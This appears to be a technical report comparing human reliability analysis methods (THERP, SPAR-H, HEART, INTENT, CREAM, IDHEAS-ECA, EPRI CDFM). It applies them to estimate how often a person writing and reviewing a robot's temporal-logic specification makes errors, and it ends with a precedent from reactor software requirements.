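| Dependence | Probability that the reviewer misses an error | Value at N = 0.1 | Value as N approaches 0 | Specifications still wrong after review |
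|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 50% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 4.7% |

The equations are easier to understand in a slightly different form. The one for moderate dependence is the same as:

1/7 + (6/7) × N

In one case out of seven, the reviewer is certain to repeat the author's failure. In the other six, the reviewer works independently and misses errors at the usual rate, N. Better reviewing lowers N but doesn't change the one-in-seven chance of repeating the author's failure. With N = 0.001 the reviewer misses 14.4% of errors, and with N = 0 the reviewer still misses 1/7, or 14.3%. Under high dependence, a reviewer with N = 0 misses half.

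The weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are round numbers chosen by judgement, so there is little reason to trust the exact floor of 14.3%. The existence of a floor is better supported, because it follows from accepting that some part of the reviewer's failure has the same source as the author's.

A team deciding whether to pay for a second reader needs to know what fraction of errors review removes. That fraction depends mainly on the level of dependence between author and reader, and barely on the author's error rate. Review removes nine errors in ten at zero dependence, about three in four at moderate dependence, and fewer than half at high dependence. The team could therefore make the right decision even if its estimate of the author's error rate were wrong by a factor of ten, but not if its estimate of dependence were that far off.

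#### Choosing the level

Kelly and Boring reproduce worksheets from SPAR-H, a later and simpler method that uses the same five equations. The analyst picks the level of dependence by answering up to four questions: whether the crew is the same, whether the two acts are close together in time, whether they take place in the same location, and whether the second person has additional cues.

If a colleague from the author's team reviews the formula immediately at the next desk, the worksheet answers are same crew, close in time and same location. These answers give complete dependence, so the review receives no credit. If the colleague waits until the following week, dependence drops to high, or to moderate if there are additional cues. If the reviewer is from a different team, dependence is moderate for an immediate review and low for a later one.

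One of the course exercises shows how a THERP analyst might make the same choice in a control room. A reactor is leaking into a connected system, and a supervisor reads out the emergency procedure while an operator carries out the actions. The analysts assessed moderate dependence between the two. That is reasonable for this job, because the operator can notice that an instruction makes no sense for the valve in question but will often do as the supervisor says. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) still used this exercise seven years later.

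Questions about crew, time, location and cues are useful for assessing attention and memory. A person who returns to the text a week later will have forgotten the wording and may notice a dropped symbol. But these questions don't cover what the two people believe, which is often what matters for specifications.

#### Shared misconceptions

Return to the author who takes "eventually" to mean "soon" and writes G(b → F c), believing that it sets a deadline for recharging. Let r be the probability that the reviewer has the same misconception, given that the author has it. A reviewer who shares it will read the clause, find the expected pattern, and approve it. A reviewer who doesn't will miss the error with the usual probability N. The probability that the reviewer misses it is therefore:

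r + (1 − r) × N

This has the same form as the handbook's equations, with r in place of the weight. Low dependence corresponds to r = 1/20, moderate to 1/7 and high to 1/2. For this kind of error, the level of dependence is the share of reviewers who believe what the author believes. If the author and reviewer learned temporal logic from the same misleading tutorial, r might be 0.9. With N = 0.1, the reviewer would then miss 91% of these errors, which is close to complete dependence. The SPAR-H worksheet would still give low dependence if the two worked in different teams and the review came a week later.

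The typed slip F ¬s is different because the author and the reviewer both know what G means, and the author's lapse of attention does not affect the reviewer's understanding. Here r is near zero, and the reviewer's 0.1 may be about right. An analyst should therefore not assign one level of dependence to a whole review, because the same two people can be nearly independent on one clause and almost fully dependent on the next.

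Unstated intentions are even harder for reviewers to catch. Suppose the manager would object to an early stop at the customer's address but never said so. The author and the reviewer both work from the manager's request, which doesn't mention this objection, and the formula matches the request. More readers of the same documents are unlikely to help, but a reviewer could get new information by working out some traces that the formula allows, including one with an early delivery, and showing them to the manager. This would count as an additional cue on the worksheet, although the worksheet's four questions give such a cue little weight when the reviewer comes from another team.

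#### More than one reviewer

A cautious team might ask three people to review the specification. If each independently misses 10% of errors, one error in a thousand survives all three reviews. The SPAR-H worksheet guards against this sort of optimism by requiring at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth.

The author's error is the first in the sequence, so the second reviewer's miss is the third and the third reviewer's miss is the fourth. Even if the first reviewer has only low dependence, the probability that all three miss the author's error is:

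0.145 × 0.229 × 0.55 ≈ 0.018

This is 18 times the independent figure. The third reviewer catches less than half of the errors the first two missed. Swain and Guttmann are stricter in Table 20-22, where they assign a second checker of routine work a miss rate of 0.5 and give no credit for any further checkers.

Analysts can also overstate dependence. If they assign it without a specific reason, they inflate the HEP and may persuade a team that a useful review is worthless. The problem with the five levels is that an analyst can choose one without saying what connects the two people.

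### Newer treatments of dependence

Two recent methods require the analyst to name the connection. Both use the term human failure event, which Boring and Gertman define as the failure or unavailability of a component, system or function because of human inaction or inappropriate action. In a reactor model, such an event might be "operators do not isolate the leak".

#### The NRC's model

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out the NRC's method for assessing dependence between two human failure events. The method centers on how the first failure changes the conditions for the second act, and it distinguishes three types of dependence. In consequential dependence, the first failure makes the next task different or harder, for example by leaving less time for it. In cognitive dependence, the two acts draw on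 the same procedures or mental models. In resource-sharing dependence, they compete for the same staff, tools or supplies.

The analyst first checks whether the events are related through shared functions or systems, location, personnel, procedures, or closeness in time. If they are unrelated, the second HEP stays the same. If the first failure always leads to the second, the second HEP becomes 1. Cases in between go on to a quick screening, a detailed analysis, or both.

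For the screening, the analyst goes through a list of ways in which each relationship could affect the second act and discards those that do not apply. Each remaining factor has a low, medium or high probability, P_d. The analyst combines these with P₂, the HEP that the second act would have by itself. With two factors, the result is:

1 − (1 − P₂) × (1 − P_d1) × (1 − P_d2)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer has a P₂ of 0.1 and that two factors apply, with values of 0.05 and 0.2. The reviewer's miss rate is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 32%.

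With one factor, the expression simplifies to P_d + (1 − P_d) × P₂. This is the THERP equation with P_d as the weight, and a P_d of 1/7 reproduces moderate dependence exactly. In THERP, the weight comes from a general impression of how closely two people are linked, while in the NRC's screening it comes from a list of specific factors that another analyst can inspect and dispute. In the detailed analysis, the analyst drops the P_d values and recalculates the second HEP under the worsened conditions with IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newer method for individual events.

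Kichline and colleagues adjust probabilities in one direction only. They note that current practice gives no credit for a success that makes later failures less likely, although the THERP handbook has equations for success after success. Under current practice, an author who gets the first clause of a specification right would not be given a lower HEP on the second, even though a correct first clause is some evidence that the author understands the notation.

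The category of cognitive dependence describes authors and reviewers well, since they may share a mental model of F. The method fits them less well because it models how the first failure affects the second act. The reviewer got the misconception from the tutorial, perhaps years before either of them saw the robot, and not from the author's mistake.

#### EPRI's common failure mechanisms

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, has a method that represents such a common source directly. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, describe the final version, which EPRI released in 2025 after four years of work. The method is meant to reduce the labour of the traditional approach, in which analysts search the risk model for every combination of human failures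 that could lead to an accident. There may be tens of thousands of combinations, and analysts treat each as fully dependent unless they can justify something else.

With the EPRI method, analysts instead look for credible mechanisms that could make several actions fail together. They add each mechanism to the fault tree as a separate event, called a dependent combination event. An OR gate combines this event with each action's individual failure, so the action fails if either occurs. Engineers have long modelled equipment this way when a single cause, such as a flood, could disable several pumps at once.

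For the robot, the combined event might be "author and reviewer both take F to mean soon". Suppose its probability is 2%, a number invented for the example. Using the earlier figure of 0.48% for slips that survive an independent review, the probability of a faulty specification after review is:

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.0048) ≈ 0.025

If the team replaces the reviewer with a more careful one who misses 1% of slips instead of 10%, the total falls only from 2.5% to about 2.05%. Nearly all of what remains is the 2% from the shared misconception, which more careful reading won't reduce. A reviewer with different training, or a better tutorial for everyone, could reduce it. Using a single miss rate with a dependence adjustment tends to obscure this choice between more careful review and reducing the misconception.

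Thornsbury and colleagues require a narrative for each combined event that explains how one mechanism would defeat every action in the group. In their example, which concerns protecting the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps, the analysts considered including six actions on cooling systems. They excluded three because their time windows did not fit the problem with the seals. They excluded a fourth because it came before the reactor shut down, and a shutdown resets the operators' thinking. A change of shift, a different goal or a success in between can also break the connection between actions. A delay between an author's writing and a reviewer's check helps only if it brings similar changes, because a week's wait alone doesn't correct a false belief about F.

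If the individual failures in a combined event have similar probabilities of a cognitive error (within a factor of ten, as a first approximation), the analyst takes the lowest of them, on the reasoning that the shared mechanism can't be more likely than any failure it causes. Otherwise, the analyst estimates the combined event directly, with the same method as for the individual failures. The THERP values for an author's wrong entry and a reviewer's miss are 0.003 and 0.1, a factor of 33 apart, and they cover slips and checking, not misconceptions. Taking the lowest value is therefore unsuitable for the robot, and the analyst would have to estimate how common the misconception is.

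The method also guards against implausibly low totals. When nothing else applies, the analyst includes the possibility that the whole crew pursues the wrong goal. Thornsbury and colleagues recommend a probability of 0.0005 for this if there is less than an hour for recovery, and 0.00005 if there is more, because extra staff can then arrive and correct the crew's priorities. The analyst also adds an event with a minimum probability to account for dependencies that the analysts have not thought of. These values reflect reactors whose design and operating experience have made wrong priorities rare, so they can't be applied to a building manager and an author who have met once. It is still possible to include a term for unidentified common causes in that case.

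A peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws in the EPRI method, but the reviewers asked for better documentation of the technical basis for identifying combined events, which they considered the method's key feature. Identifying these events is also the hardest part of applying the method to specifications. An analyst would need to know which misconceptions people have about formulas and how often two people on the same project share one, and reactor data can't provide either.

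## Estimates for the same task from HEART, SPAR-H, CREAM and IDHEAS-ECA

The THERP estimate of 4.7% for the robot's specification covers only slips by an author who knows what to write. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) made a similar criticism of reactor studies in *INTENT*. They argued that THERP's errors of commission are wrong selections and faulty execution, so analysts who rely on it leave out cases in which a person correctly carries out a wrong intention. Several other methods have categories for thinking as well as acting, and an analyst could apply each of them to the robot's specification.

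To keep conditions fixed, the comparison uses two hypothetical people who each write the robot's formula from the manager's request. The experienced author has used temporal logic for years and has adequate written guidance. The newcomer has practised for less than six months and has ambiguous guidance. Both have an ordinary amount of time, and nobody checks the result. All other conditions stay at each method's neutral setting.

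### One probability for the whole task: HEART and SPAR-H

#### HEART

The British ergonomist J. C. Williams introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the 1980s. The analyst chooses the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal HEP, and then looks through a list of error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum effect E, the factor by which it can multiply the HEP at its worst. The analyst judges what proportion A of that effect applies, from 0 to 1:

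HEP = nominal HEP × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

Four of the generic tasks could describe somebody who writes specifications, depending on the person and the job.

| Generic task in HEART | Nominal HEP | When it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | a first formula, copied together from a tutorial |
| Complex, requiring a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | most original specifications |
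| Routine, highly practised and rapid, with little skill needed | 0.02 | the hundredth "never enter this area" clause |
| Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | filling in a tested template |

The complex task is the best match for writing the robot's specification, because no procedure specifies which symbols to write and the author has to understand both the manager's wishes and the notation. But the task description doesn't include size, so a formula with eight items and a specification with eight hundred both get 0.16. The stairwell clause, which is close to routine, also gets the same estimate as the ordering of collection and delivery, which is not.

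For the experienced author, the relevant condition is a lack of independent checking or testing of the output, which has a maximum effect of 3. An analyst might apply half of it, because authors usually try a few traces themselves:

0.16 × [(3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1] = 0.16 × 2 = 0.32

An analyst who gives the author no credit for those traces applies the full factor and gets 0.48.

The newcomer has two further conditions, inexperience and poor information from procedures, each with a maximum effect of 3. At half strength, each condition doubles the HEP, and together they raise it to 1.28, which the analyst has to cut to 1 because a probability can't be higher. At a quarter strength, each multiplies the HEP by 1.5, which gives 0.72. The description of the newcomer gives the analyst little basis for choosing between a half and a quarter.

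#### SPAR-H

SPAR-H, whose dependence worksheet appeared earlier, has only two categories. Diagnosis, with a nominal HEP of 0.01, covers working out what is going on and deciding what to do. Action, at 0.001, covers doing it. These rates are not an independent check on THERP. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), a review for the NRC, reports that they were calibrated against THERP and another method derived from THERP.

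Most possible errors in the robot's formula fall under diagnosis, which covers working out what the manager wants and choosing clauses that express it. Typing the clauses is the action. The diagnosis category fits this task imperfectly, because diagnosis in a control room means explaining a plant's behaviour from its instruments, while the author has no instruments and is deciding how the robot should behave in future.

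The analyst rates eight factors, including complexity, experience, procedures and available time. Each rating has a multiplier, and the analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by the product of these multipliers, M. For the experienced author, moderate complexity (a multiplier of 2) raises the diagnosis HEP from 0.01 to 0.02. The action HEP also doubles, to 0.002, but this has little effect on the estimate.

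The newcomer has low experience (10) and poor procedures (5) as well, so M is 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, and simple multiplication would give a probability of exactly 1. SPAR-H has a correction for cases in which three or more factors are adverse. With p as the nominal HEP, it is:

HEP = p × M / [p × (M − 1) + 1]

0.01 × 100 / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.50

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 100 gives 100 to 99, which makes an error slightly more likely than not. The odds can grow without limit, but the corresponding probability always stays below 1.

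The correction starts only at the third adverse factor, so adding that factor may hardly raise the HEP, or may even lower it. Low experience and poor procedures alone multiply 0.01 by 50, which gives 0.50 without the correction, so the task's complexity adds almost nothing to the newcomer's result. If the guidance were incomplete, with a multiplier of 20, those two factors would give 2.0, which the analyst would cap at 1. Adding moderate complexity would then trigger the correction and lower the HEP to 0.80.

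SPAR-H's treatment of time is an even bigger problem for this application. It multiplies a diagnosis HEP by 0.01 when the time available is "expansive", meaning more than twice what the task needs and over half an hour. A free week would therefore lower the estimate for a newcomer from 50% to 1%. The earlier objection to THERP's diagnosis table applies here too, since someone writing a formula gets no new signals as time passes.

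### Bounds for wrong decisions: INTENT

Researchers at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory developed INTENT to estimate the probabilities of what they called errors of intention. They searched an existing database of error rates and found none for such errors. They also reviewed more than 250 reports of events at plants, kept those in which staff had deliberately taken the wrong action, and compiled a list of twenty sources of error.

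The probabilities are expert judgements. Seven human factors specialists estimated each error's HEP twice, once with every relevant condition at its best and once with every condition badly degraded. Each specialist decided which conditions were relevant. Gertman and colleagues considered a more structured way to elicit the estimates, but it required calibration tasks with known error rates, and they could not find suitable ones.

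The table lists four of the twenty sources that could apply to the robot and one that could not.

| Source of error in INTENT | Lower bound | Upper bound | Possible case for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms noticed but wrongly interpreted | 0.0042 | 0.10 | the author reads the request and misunderstands it |
| Right diagnosis, wrong response from habit | 0.0039 | 0.22 | the author uses the familiar pattern G(a → F b) where delay matters |
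| Inadequate communication leads to improper action | 0.0033 | 0.20 | the manager never mentions early stops |
| Checkers tolerate a discrepancy | 0.0012 | 0.12 | a reviewer notices F ¬s and lets it pass |
| Staff violate a procedure and devise their own formulas | 0.0016 | 0.047 | none |

The last one concerns staff who do their own rough calculations instead of using those in the procedures. It looks relevant only because of the word "formulas".

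To place an estimate between the bounds, the analyst rates eleven performance shaping factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each has a weight for the error in question, and the weights add up to about 100. The weighted sum x therefore runs from about 100 to about 500. With L and U as the lower and upper bounds, the HEP is:

HEP = exp{[(ln U − ln L) / 3.29] × z + (ln U + ln L) / 2}

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction (500 − x)/400 of the area to its left. The formula treats L and U as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, so 3.29 is twice the 1.645 used for error factors. A mid-range site has x near 300, so z is near 0 and the HEP is near the geometric mean of the bounds. At the bottom of the scale, z is infinite, so the analyst has to use the upper bound.

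"Wrong interpretation" is the best single match for the robot. If the experienced author's factors all get the middle rating, the human error probability (HEP) is about 0.02. For the newcomer, giving experience and procedures the worst rating lowers x by 36 points and raises the HEP to only 0.026, whereas the same two factors multiply the SPAR-H estimate by 25.

Gertman and colleagues worked through one example, home-made formulas at a badly run plant, and got 0.011. Their calculation combines the bounds for that error with the weights for a different one. Using the right weights still gives 0.011, which is further evidence that the ratings matter little in INTENT.

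A more serious difficulty in applying these values to specifications is that Gertman and colleagues meant them for people already in a situation that invites error, which they thought was rare. An analyst would normally multiply the values by the probability of getting into that situation. But someone turning an informal request into logic has to interpret the request every time, so that probability would be close to 1.

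Early estimates for errors of intention rested on weak evidence. In the 1980s, Ujita, a reactor safety researcher, used a rule of thumb that errors of commission were a tenth as likely as errors of omission, and errors of intention a tenth as likely as errors of commission. With THERP's 0.003 for an omission, the rule gives 0.00003 for an error of intention, nearly 700 times lower than INTENT's 0.02. Gertman and colleagues rejected the rule because they thought such varied errors were unlikely to share a single rate. They also asked analysts to use INTENT's values with care until field data could replace them.

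### Probabilities for separate stages of thought: CREAM and IDHEAS-ECA

#### CREAM

Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist, published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998. Its basic version gives a range of human error probability (HEP) for the whole task, based on how much control people have over their work. An author who plans ahead and follows known rules is in "tactical" control, with an HEP between 0.001 and 0.1. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, so an analyst who needs a single number would use the extended version.

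The extended version of CREAM splits thought and action into observation, interpretation, planning and execution. For each step of the task, the analyst identifies which of these the step requires and the most likely way it could fail. Writing a specification depends mainly on interpretation and planning.

| Function | Failure type | Nominal HEP | Possible case for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Faulty diagnosis | 0.2 | takes "eventually" to mean "soon" |
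| Interpretation | Decision error | 0.01 | understands both readings of the request and picks the wrong one |
| Interpretation | Delayed interpretation | 0.01 | none, without a deadline |
| Planning | Priority error | 0.01 | lets the delivery come before recharging |
| Planning | Inadequate plan | 0.01 | never considers an early delivery |

Inadequate plan is a natural description of the missing clause ¬d U p. Interpretation is harder. The author who misunderstands F has a false picture of what the formula means, which sounds like faulty diagnosis. But Hollnagel's category is about explaining the state of a system, and one could argue that the author has understood the system and made a wrong decision about how to describe it. If the analyst chooses faulty diagnosis, the experienced author's estimate is:

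1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.21

Choosing decision error gives 0.02. Both choices are defensible, and one is ten times the other.

CREAM multiplies each nominal HEP by weights for nine common performance conditions. Inadequate training has a weight of 5 for both interpretation and planning. Inappropriate procedures have a weight of 5 for planning and 1 for interpretation. The newcomer's planning HEP is therefore 0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25. Combined with an HEP of 0.05 for decision error, this gives a total error probability of about 29%. If the interpretation failure is faulty diagnosis instead of decision error, its HEP is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so an error is certain.

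#### IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC developed its newest method because analysts had begun to apply HRA to situations beyond the scope of older methods. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, divides an action into critical tasks, each of which must succeed. A critical task has five possible failure modes: failure of detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution or coordination between teams. The analyst includes only the modes relevant to the task and assesses each on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded.

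The base HEP of a failure mode depends on three factors: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The analyst looks up a probability for each and combines them:

base HEP = 1 − (1 − P_familiarity) × (1 − P_information) × (1 − P_complexity)

If none of the three causes any difficulty, the tables prescribe a minimum of 0.0001 for detection and execution and 0.001 for the other failure modes. Seventeen further factors, such as training and procedures, have weights w, and the analyst adds up what each contributes beyond 1:

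HEP = base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

R is a credit for recovery, normally 1. A separate term is the probability of running out of time, which is negligible for an author without a deadline.

In the robot example, understanding means grasping what the manager wants. The complexity table lists 0.01 for tasks that require a high level of comprehension. Decisionmaking includes developing a new plan, which has a value of 0.05, and a formula is a kind of plan for what the robot must do. In a reactor, though, a plan is a series of actions by people who can see whether it is working and change course. Reading the request and typing the formula are simple enough for the minimum values.

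The last two columns of the table add the weights for missing peer checks. For the newcomer, they also add the weights for inexperience and an ambiguous procedure.

| Failure mode | Possible error | Base HEP | Experienced author, no check | Newcomer, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | overlooks a sentence in the request | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00125 |
| Understanding | misjudges what the manager wants | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.071 |
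| Decisionmaking | settles on a formula that allows too much | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.355 |
| Execution | types F for G | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| At least one | | 6.0% | 6.7% | 40% |

Nearly all of each total comes from one entry, the 0.05 for developing a plan. An analyst who considers the formula a straightforward choice and finds nothing hard to understand would use the minimum values throughout, and the total with peer checking would then be 0.2% instead of 6.0%.

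Other entries would raise this estimate. If the manager has left out a small part of the key information, such as the objection to early stops, the error probabilities for understanding and decisionmaking each rise by 0.05, and the experienced author's 6.7% becomes about 17%. The familiarity table also has an entry of 0.026 for mismatched mental models, which seems to fit the author who takes "eventually" to mean "soon". Adding it gives 21%. However, 0.026 can only describe a situation where such a mismatch is a risk, because an author who actually has the misconception will get the recharging clause wrong almost every time.

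#### What a missing check costs

In IDHEAS-ECA, a lack of peer checking multiplies the HEP by 10 for detection and execution, but by only 1.1 for understanding and decisionmaking. The 10 comes from error data, but the NRC uses 1.1 as a placeholder wherever the literature suggests that a factor does harm without giving numbers. The difference is therefore only weak evidence for the earlier argument that a second reader catches slips but seldom catches misconceptions.

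Adding a reviewer to the calculation afterwards also risks counting some recovery twice, because the base values come from people who checked their own work or had colleagues who did. The NRC supplies no standard values for R. It allows extra credit only if there is a way back to the failed step, something to reveal the failure, someone responsible for noticing it, and enough time. Showing the manager a trace with a long delay before charging would reveal the author's misconception about F, but rereading G(b → F c) would not.

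#### Adding or multiplying

The newcomer's estimate depends heavily on the decision to add weights rather than multiply them. For decisionmaking, the weights are 3 for inexperience, 5 for an ambiguous procedure and 1.1 for the missing check. Adding each weight's excess over 1 to a base of 1 gives a factor of 7.1. Multiplying the weights, as SPAR-H would, gives 16.5 and raises the total for the specification from 40% to about 86%.

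Researchers have not settled whether the factors should be added or multiplied. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight people who had developed or studied HRA methods, and most said the form of their equations, often multiplication, was a matter of historical convention. The few papers that directly examine the question favour addition. But most interviewees believed that the factors interact, which might favour multiplication, and the review recommends experiments that vary three factors at a time. None of the methods in the review separates base factors from modifying ones as IDHEAS-ECA does. The NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, the 2021 report on IDHEAS-ECA's parent method, lists validation of the quantification model among the areas that need further research.

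### The results side by side

| Method | Category used | Unit of the HEP | Experienced author | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Omitting an item or writing it wrongly | item, combined over eight | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| HEART | Complex task | whole task | 32% | 72% to 100% |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis | whole task | 2% | 50% |
| INTENT | Wrong interpretation | one decision | 2% | 2.6% |
| CREAM | Interpretation and planning | step, two combined | 2% or 21% | 29% or 100% |
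| IDHEAS-ECA | Four failure modes | critical task, here the whole specification | 6.7% | 40% |

The estimates for the experienced author differ by a factor of 16, and those for the newcomer by a factor of nearly 40. The estimates do not all cover the same errors. The THERP estimate leaves out misunderstandings, the INTENT and CREAM estimates leave out typing slips, and the SPAR-H estimate leaves out the small contribution from action.

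Three methods give 2% for the experienced author, but their agreement is not good evidence for that value. CREAM gives 2% under only one of two plausible categories, and INTENT's value is the middle of a range that seven people chose. The methods are also partly based on one another. For inexperience, IDHEAS-ECA and HEART both use a factor of 3 and describe a newly qualified tradesman who is not yet an expert.

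#### Method, category and ratings

Some of the spread comes from the methods themselves. HEART and IDHEAS-ECA both have an entry for work that requires a high level of comprehension, with nominal values of 0.16 in HEART and 0.01 in IDHEAS-ECA. These values exaggerate the gap because HEART's covers the entire task, while IDHEAS-ECA's covers one failure mode. Once IDHEAS-ECA's other failure modes are included, the estimates for the experienced author are 32% from HEART and 6.7% from IDHEAS-ECA, a factor of about five.

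The choice of category can matter more than that. In HEART, the nominal HEP is 0.02 if the analyst calls the job routine, 0.16 if complex and 0.55 if totally unfamiliar, a 27-fold range. In IDHEAS-ECA, treating the formula as a new plan that demands close comprehension, instead of a straightforward choice, also changes the HEP by a factor of about 27. In CREAM, the factor was ten. Two sensible analysts might choose different categories after watching the same author at work.

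The same change in ratings affects the estimates very differently across methods. Replacing the experienced author with the newcomer multiplies the SPAR-H estimate by 25 and the IDHEAS-ECA estimate by six, but doubles THERP's and raises INTENT's by only a quarter. Whether training appears to be worth the money would therefore depend largely on the choice of method. SPAR-H is especially sensitive, since rating the available time generously is enough to lower the newcomer's estimate from 50% to 1%.

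The result also depends on how analysts divide the task, even if they agree about the author. The NRC advises using as few critical tasks as possible and splitting an action only where conditions differ between its parts. An analyst who instead treats each of the robot's eight items as a critical task, with the same ratings, gets 43% for the experienced author rather than 6.7%. Applying HEART's 0.32 to each item gives 95%. Both calculations assume that errors on different items are independent. They also assume that defining "the stairwell" takes as much planning as the whole formula, which is hard to believe. A reader who saw only the final percentage could not tell that these assumptions had been made.

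These factors of five, 27 and 25 come from one example and deliberately contrasting choices, so they indicate how far an estimate can move. Measuring how far real analysts disagree takes experiments.

The estimated benefit of a second reader also differs between methods. An independent reader removes 90% of errors in the THERP calculation, half in HEART (if the missing check had half its maximum effect), and about a ninth in IDHEAS-ECA. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which errors authors make. In THERP's tables every error is a slip, and an independent reader is good at finding slips. In the IDHEAS-ECA estimate, slips account for only about 0.2 of the 6.7 percentage points, and the reader's benefit for the rest depends on a placeholder value. Counting how many errors in real specifications are slips would do more to resolve the difference than applying a seventh method.

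## Idaho National Laboratory's application of THERP to software requirements

The closest published precedent for applying HRA to a formal objective is BAHAMAS (Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software), a method for predicting failures in reactor software. Tate Shorthill and Heng Ban of the University of Pittsburgh developed it with Han Bao and Hongbin Zhang of Idaho National Laboratory. BAHAMAS uses THERP to estimate how often people make errors when they write a system's requirements and turn them into code. The requirements are technical documents, not temporal logic, but the engineers, like the robot author, have to state in advance what a machine should do, and the machine will then do what they wrote.

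### From a missed shutdown back to the engineers

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software*, assume that software performs exactly as its developers designed it. Software doesn't wear out as a valve does, so any incorrect behavior comes from a fault that someone introduced. An analyst can therefore estimate the probability of a fault from the developers' tasks, without running the software. This suited the team, who had design documents for the shutdown system of the APR-1400, a Korean reactor, but no public information about its code.

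The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software* (2018) had linked the quality of development work to the number of defects left in the software. The model's developers needed three rounds of expert opinion to build it and fill in the numbers. The BAHAMAS team wanted to rely less on experts and took their numbers from HRA. But THERP's diagnosis values came from a consensus of specialists, so this partly replaces software experts' judgement with older judgements about control rooms.

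The case study examines how the shutdown system's bistable processors could fail to send a shutdown signal when one is needed. These processors compare measurements such as coolant flow and steam pressure with set limits, and should send a signal to shut the reactor down when a measurement crosses its limit. The team traced the failure to two activities, developing the requirements and developing software that fulfils them. They connected the two in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead into it. The connections are simple in this case because an error in either activity puts a fault in the processor.

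The team left incorrect limits out of its analysis. Each of the eleven limits could be right, too high or too low, which gives 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations, too many to model one by one. The team argued that these errors were negligible because the plant's physics links the measurements. If the limit for coolant flow is wrong, a loss of flow will still push another measurement past its limit. The robot has no such backup for its definition of a low battery. If the author sets the threshold at 2% instead of 20%, no other clause will send the robot to the charger.

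### Eight tasks and two totals

Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020) had no project to observe, so in *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis* they took eight tasks from international engineering standards. An engineer, an engineering leader and a project manager perform the first five as a group, and the stakeholders (the client) review the results. The engineer performs the last three alone, and the leader and the project manager both review them.

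The table shows the probability of an error in each task, per million attempts. The general case represents typical safety software for reactors, and the specific case represents the system under study. Bao and colleagues published the nominal values, the levels of dependence and the two reviewed totals. The other figures follow from these inputs and THERP's dependence equations.

| Task | Nominal HEP | After credit for the previous task | After review, general case | After review, specific case |
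|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the scope | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| Define the purpose | 100 | 50 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Define the parameters of operation | 100 | 50 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Define interfaces | 100 | 50 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Identify codes and standards | 100 | 86 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Define the quality assurance and testing plan | 5,991 | 2,996 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Create technical specifications | 5,991 | 2,996 | 65.6 | 24.7 |
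| Communicate design specifications | 5,991 | 5,691 | 124.7 | 46.9 |
| Total | 18,473 | 12,018 | 304 | 162 |

The last two totals are the published results, 0.000304 and 0.000162.

"Create technical specifications" is the task most like writing the robot's formula. Its nominal HEP combines an omission and a commission, each at THERP's default of 0.003:

0.003 + 0.003 − 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.005991

The engineer has just completed the testing plan, and the analysts assigned high dependence on that success, which halves the HEP to about 0.0030. In the general case, every reviewer has moderate dependence. The analysts also gave each reviewer the same HEP as the person doing the task, so the probability of missing an error is (1 + 6 × 0.005991) / 7, or about 0.148. With two reviewers, the probability that an error remains is:

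0.0029955 × 0.148 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0000656

In the specific case, the first reviewer of this task has low dependence and misses 5.6% of errors instead of 14.8%. The only difference between the two columns is that, for each of six tasks, one reviewer's dependence changes from moderate to low. Nobody had found that the real project reviewed its requirements more carefully than usual.

Bao and colleagues assigned each of the five group tasks an error probability of 0.0001, THERP's value for a control-room team that has had an hour to diagnose an abnormal event. They reasoned that a group writing requirements also has to diagnose a situation, and that an hour's meeting is a reasonable time to define a scope. By the same reasoning, a half-hour meeting would raise each of the five values to 0.001 and the general total from 304 to 738 per million.

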